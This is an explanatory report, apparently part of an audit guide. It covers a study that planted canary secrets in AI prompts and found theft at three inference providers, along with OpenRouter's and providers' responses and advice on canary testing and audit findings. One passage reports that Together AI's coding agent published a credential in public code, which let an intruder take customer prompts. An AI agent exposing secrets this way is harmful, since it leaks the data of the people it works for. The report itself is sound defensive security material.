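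The researchers sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained unique secrets, such as a password, a web link or a working AWS key to an empty account. Faisal's *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (2026) explains that each secret went to one provider in one prompt, and that Moore controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), the researchers could therefore trace an attempt to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

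The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July. In the largest, attackers stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. Those requests contained about 200 AWS keys. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the attackers tested some keys within hours, searched for more secrets and tried to create their own Bedrock keys. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before a model ran. Dragos concluded that the attackers were copying traffic as it arrived. None of the three providers knew about the theft until Dragos told them.

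In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention flag. The providers may not have stored these requests, since an intruder could have copied them as they arrived, and the flag covers only storage.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. Sellers on an AI marketplace offered models at the lowest prices, switched on request logging and read what customers sent. One seller, on a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. A key this person tested had reached the marketplace through a different router, which forwarded some of its traffic there without telling customers. Dragos mapped about 2,000 routes by sending image links and slightly faulty requests that exposed each system along the way. Several hundred routes included a system Dragos couldn't identify. A deployer that checks only the first company on its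 route could therefore miss a later one that reads its prompts.

A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos didn't name, opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero data retention or no data collection. Prompts sent to American companies that host the lab's models had the same result. In one case, somebody posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so somebody must have kept a copy. Dragos took this as evidence of a stored prompt, though a stored list of links would also explain it.

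### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

OpenRouter, an aggregator that routes requests to many of these providers, announced its response on 22 November. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it removed three providers, ended zero data retention eligibility for 125 endpoints, and notified all customers who might be affected. Constantin (2026) notes in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that OpenRouter ended eligibility for some of the 125 as a precaution. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Dragos's method for regular use and will require validation before it restores an endpoint's eligibility.

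OpenRouter had not named the three removed providers by 1 December, and neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether they are the three providers that Dragos found had been breached. A customer therefore has no list of names to check and has to ask OpenRouter which providers handled its requests.

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) confirmed a leak of some customers' prompts from June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the company had collected samples of prompts for software testing and stored them privately. An AI coding agent then published a credential for that store in the company's public code, and an intruder used it to download the samples and test the secrets in them. Five of those secrets were Dragos's canaries, so Together AI's account supports Dragos's method. The company has since made zero data retention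 the default for new accounts, which should keep prompts out of stores like this one.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, replied on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged them and opened some automatically, even when the request was marked for zero data retention. MiniMax has switched this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the logged links. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached outsiders. Novita, which offers MiniMax's models, confirmed that it had forwarded some requests to MiniMax. Atlas Cloud, another reseller, advised customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of MiniMax's models as exposed.

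MiniMax's explanation may well be honest, but even harmless scanning breaks the promise as most customers would understand it. If an insurer had put a private link to a claim file in a prompt, a stranger's software would have opened the file.

### What a canary can and cannot establish

A certificate shows that an auditor examined certain controls during a past period and found them acceptable. A canary, such as a key placed in only one prompt, tests the route that the insurer's prompts take today, including through companies the insurer has never heard of. If somebody uses that key, then somebody has read the prompt. This disproves any claim that nobody could read it, even if the controls were certified.

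A used key or an opened link doesn't always show who was responsible or which promise they broke. A key used within an hour could mean a thief copied the request in transit, while a key first used a month later means somebody stored it. An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because security software often opens links automatically, and a model with web search may open one to answer the question.

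The insurer could run a small version of the study. It would send invented claims, each with its own canary key, to every host in its catalogue, some with zero data retention switched on and some without. The gateway may store these prompts too, so the insurer should also put a few canary keys in its own logs and send them to nobody. If somebody uses one of those, the leak is inside the insurer. The test would take a few dollars in tokens, a day or two of an engineer's time, and somebody to investigate if a key is used. The insurer should first check that its contracts allow such tests.

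Silence is much weaker evidence. A thief may want source code or medical records and ignore keys, may recognise a decoy, or may sell the prompts to somebody who waits. A provider could train a model on the text without anyone ever trying the key. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that a host leaks prompts, and that a leak would trigger its canaries 40% of the time. If nothing happens, the chance of a leak falls only to

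(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90) ≈ 6%

The insurer should send canaries often. If an intruder copies traffic for six hours in a month, a canary sent once a day at a random time has about a 25% chance of being among the stolen requests, while one sent every hour is certain to be. The insurer should also keep watching old canaries for months, since somebody was still using one of Dragos's stolen keys three weeks after first trying it.

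For the same reason, Dragos's count of three breached providers is a minimum. The study can't show what share of providers leak, because those with no detected leak may still have leaked. But it is strong evidence that a zero data retention setting shouldn't be the only protection for text that would do serious harm if it leaked. The insurer can keep passwords and private links out of prompts, and send its most sensitive records directly to a host it has assessed or to a model on its own computers.

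### Findings and follow-up

A finding should let somebody who missed the audit understand the failure and fix its cause. The auditor might write up Dunlin like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The gateway refuses requests for a model after its approval expires |
| What happened | It forwarded 1,800 requests for Dunlin 1 between 1 and 12 November |
| Cause | An update switched the gateway to trial mode, and nobody tested it afterwards |
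| Effect | Repair invoices, some with bank details, went to a model whose approval had lapsed. No sign of a leak |
| Correction | Send a forbidden test request after each update and once a day, and alert the person on call if it succeeds |
| Owner and deadline | Head of IT, 28 February 2027 |
| Retest | Put a test gateway in trial mode and confirm that the alert arrives |

The cause is the part auditors most often get wrong. Reminding engineers to report faults would leave the next update just as dangerous, even though it's true that the engineer didn't report this one. The daily test request would have shortened the failure from 12 days to one.

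The auditor should close a finding only after the retest, since a ticket marked "done" shows only that someone believes the work is finished. If the insurer delays a correction, the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines call for a formal decision to accept the risk. That decision needs a named owner and an end date, or it becomes a permanent exception. Under the guidelines, auditors also check whether vendors must provide evidence that they have fixed their own faults, and whether earlier findings shape later audits. The insurer's next audit should begin with anything that failed in this one.

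### How often organisations look for unapproved AI

IBM's 2025 breach study found that only 34% of organisations with AI governance policies regularly audited for unapproved AI. Of the breached organisations in the study, 63% had no such policy or were still writing one. If those organisations did no audits, only about 13% of the whole sample (34% of 37%) audited regularly. The true share could be a little higher, because a company can audit without a policy. The figures are self-reported, and the study doesn't define "regular". They also predate the rise in shadow AI incidents reported in IBM's 2026 study. That rise may have led more companies to audit.

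The Cloud Security Alliance asks for an independent assessment at least once a year, and again after significant changes. An annual schedule is reasonable for a full audit but too slow for finding unapproved tools. A tool that a team adopts at a random time would run for six months on average before an annual search found it, or about six weeks before a quarterly search did. Once the auditor has built the reconciliation, the insurer's own staff can repeat it every month in a few hours, and the auditor can check each year that they did.
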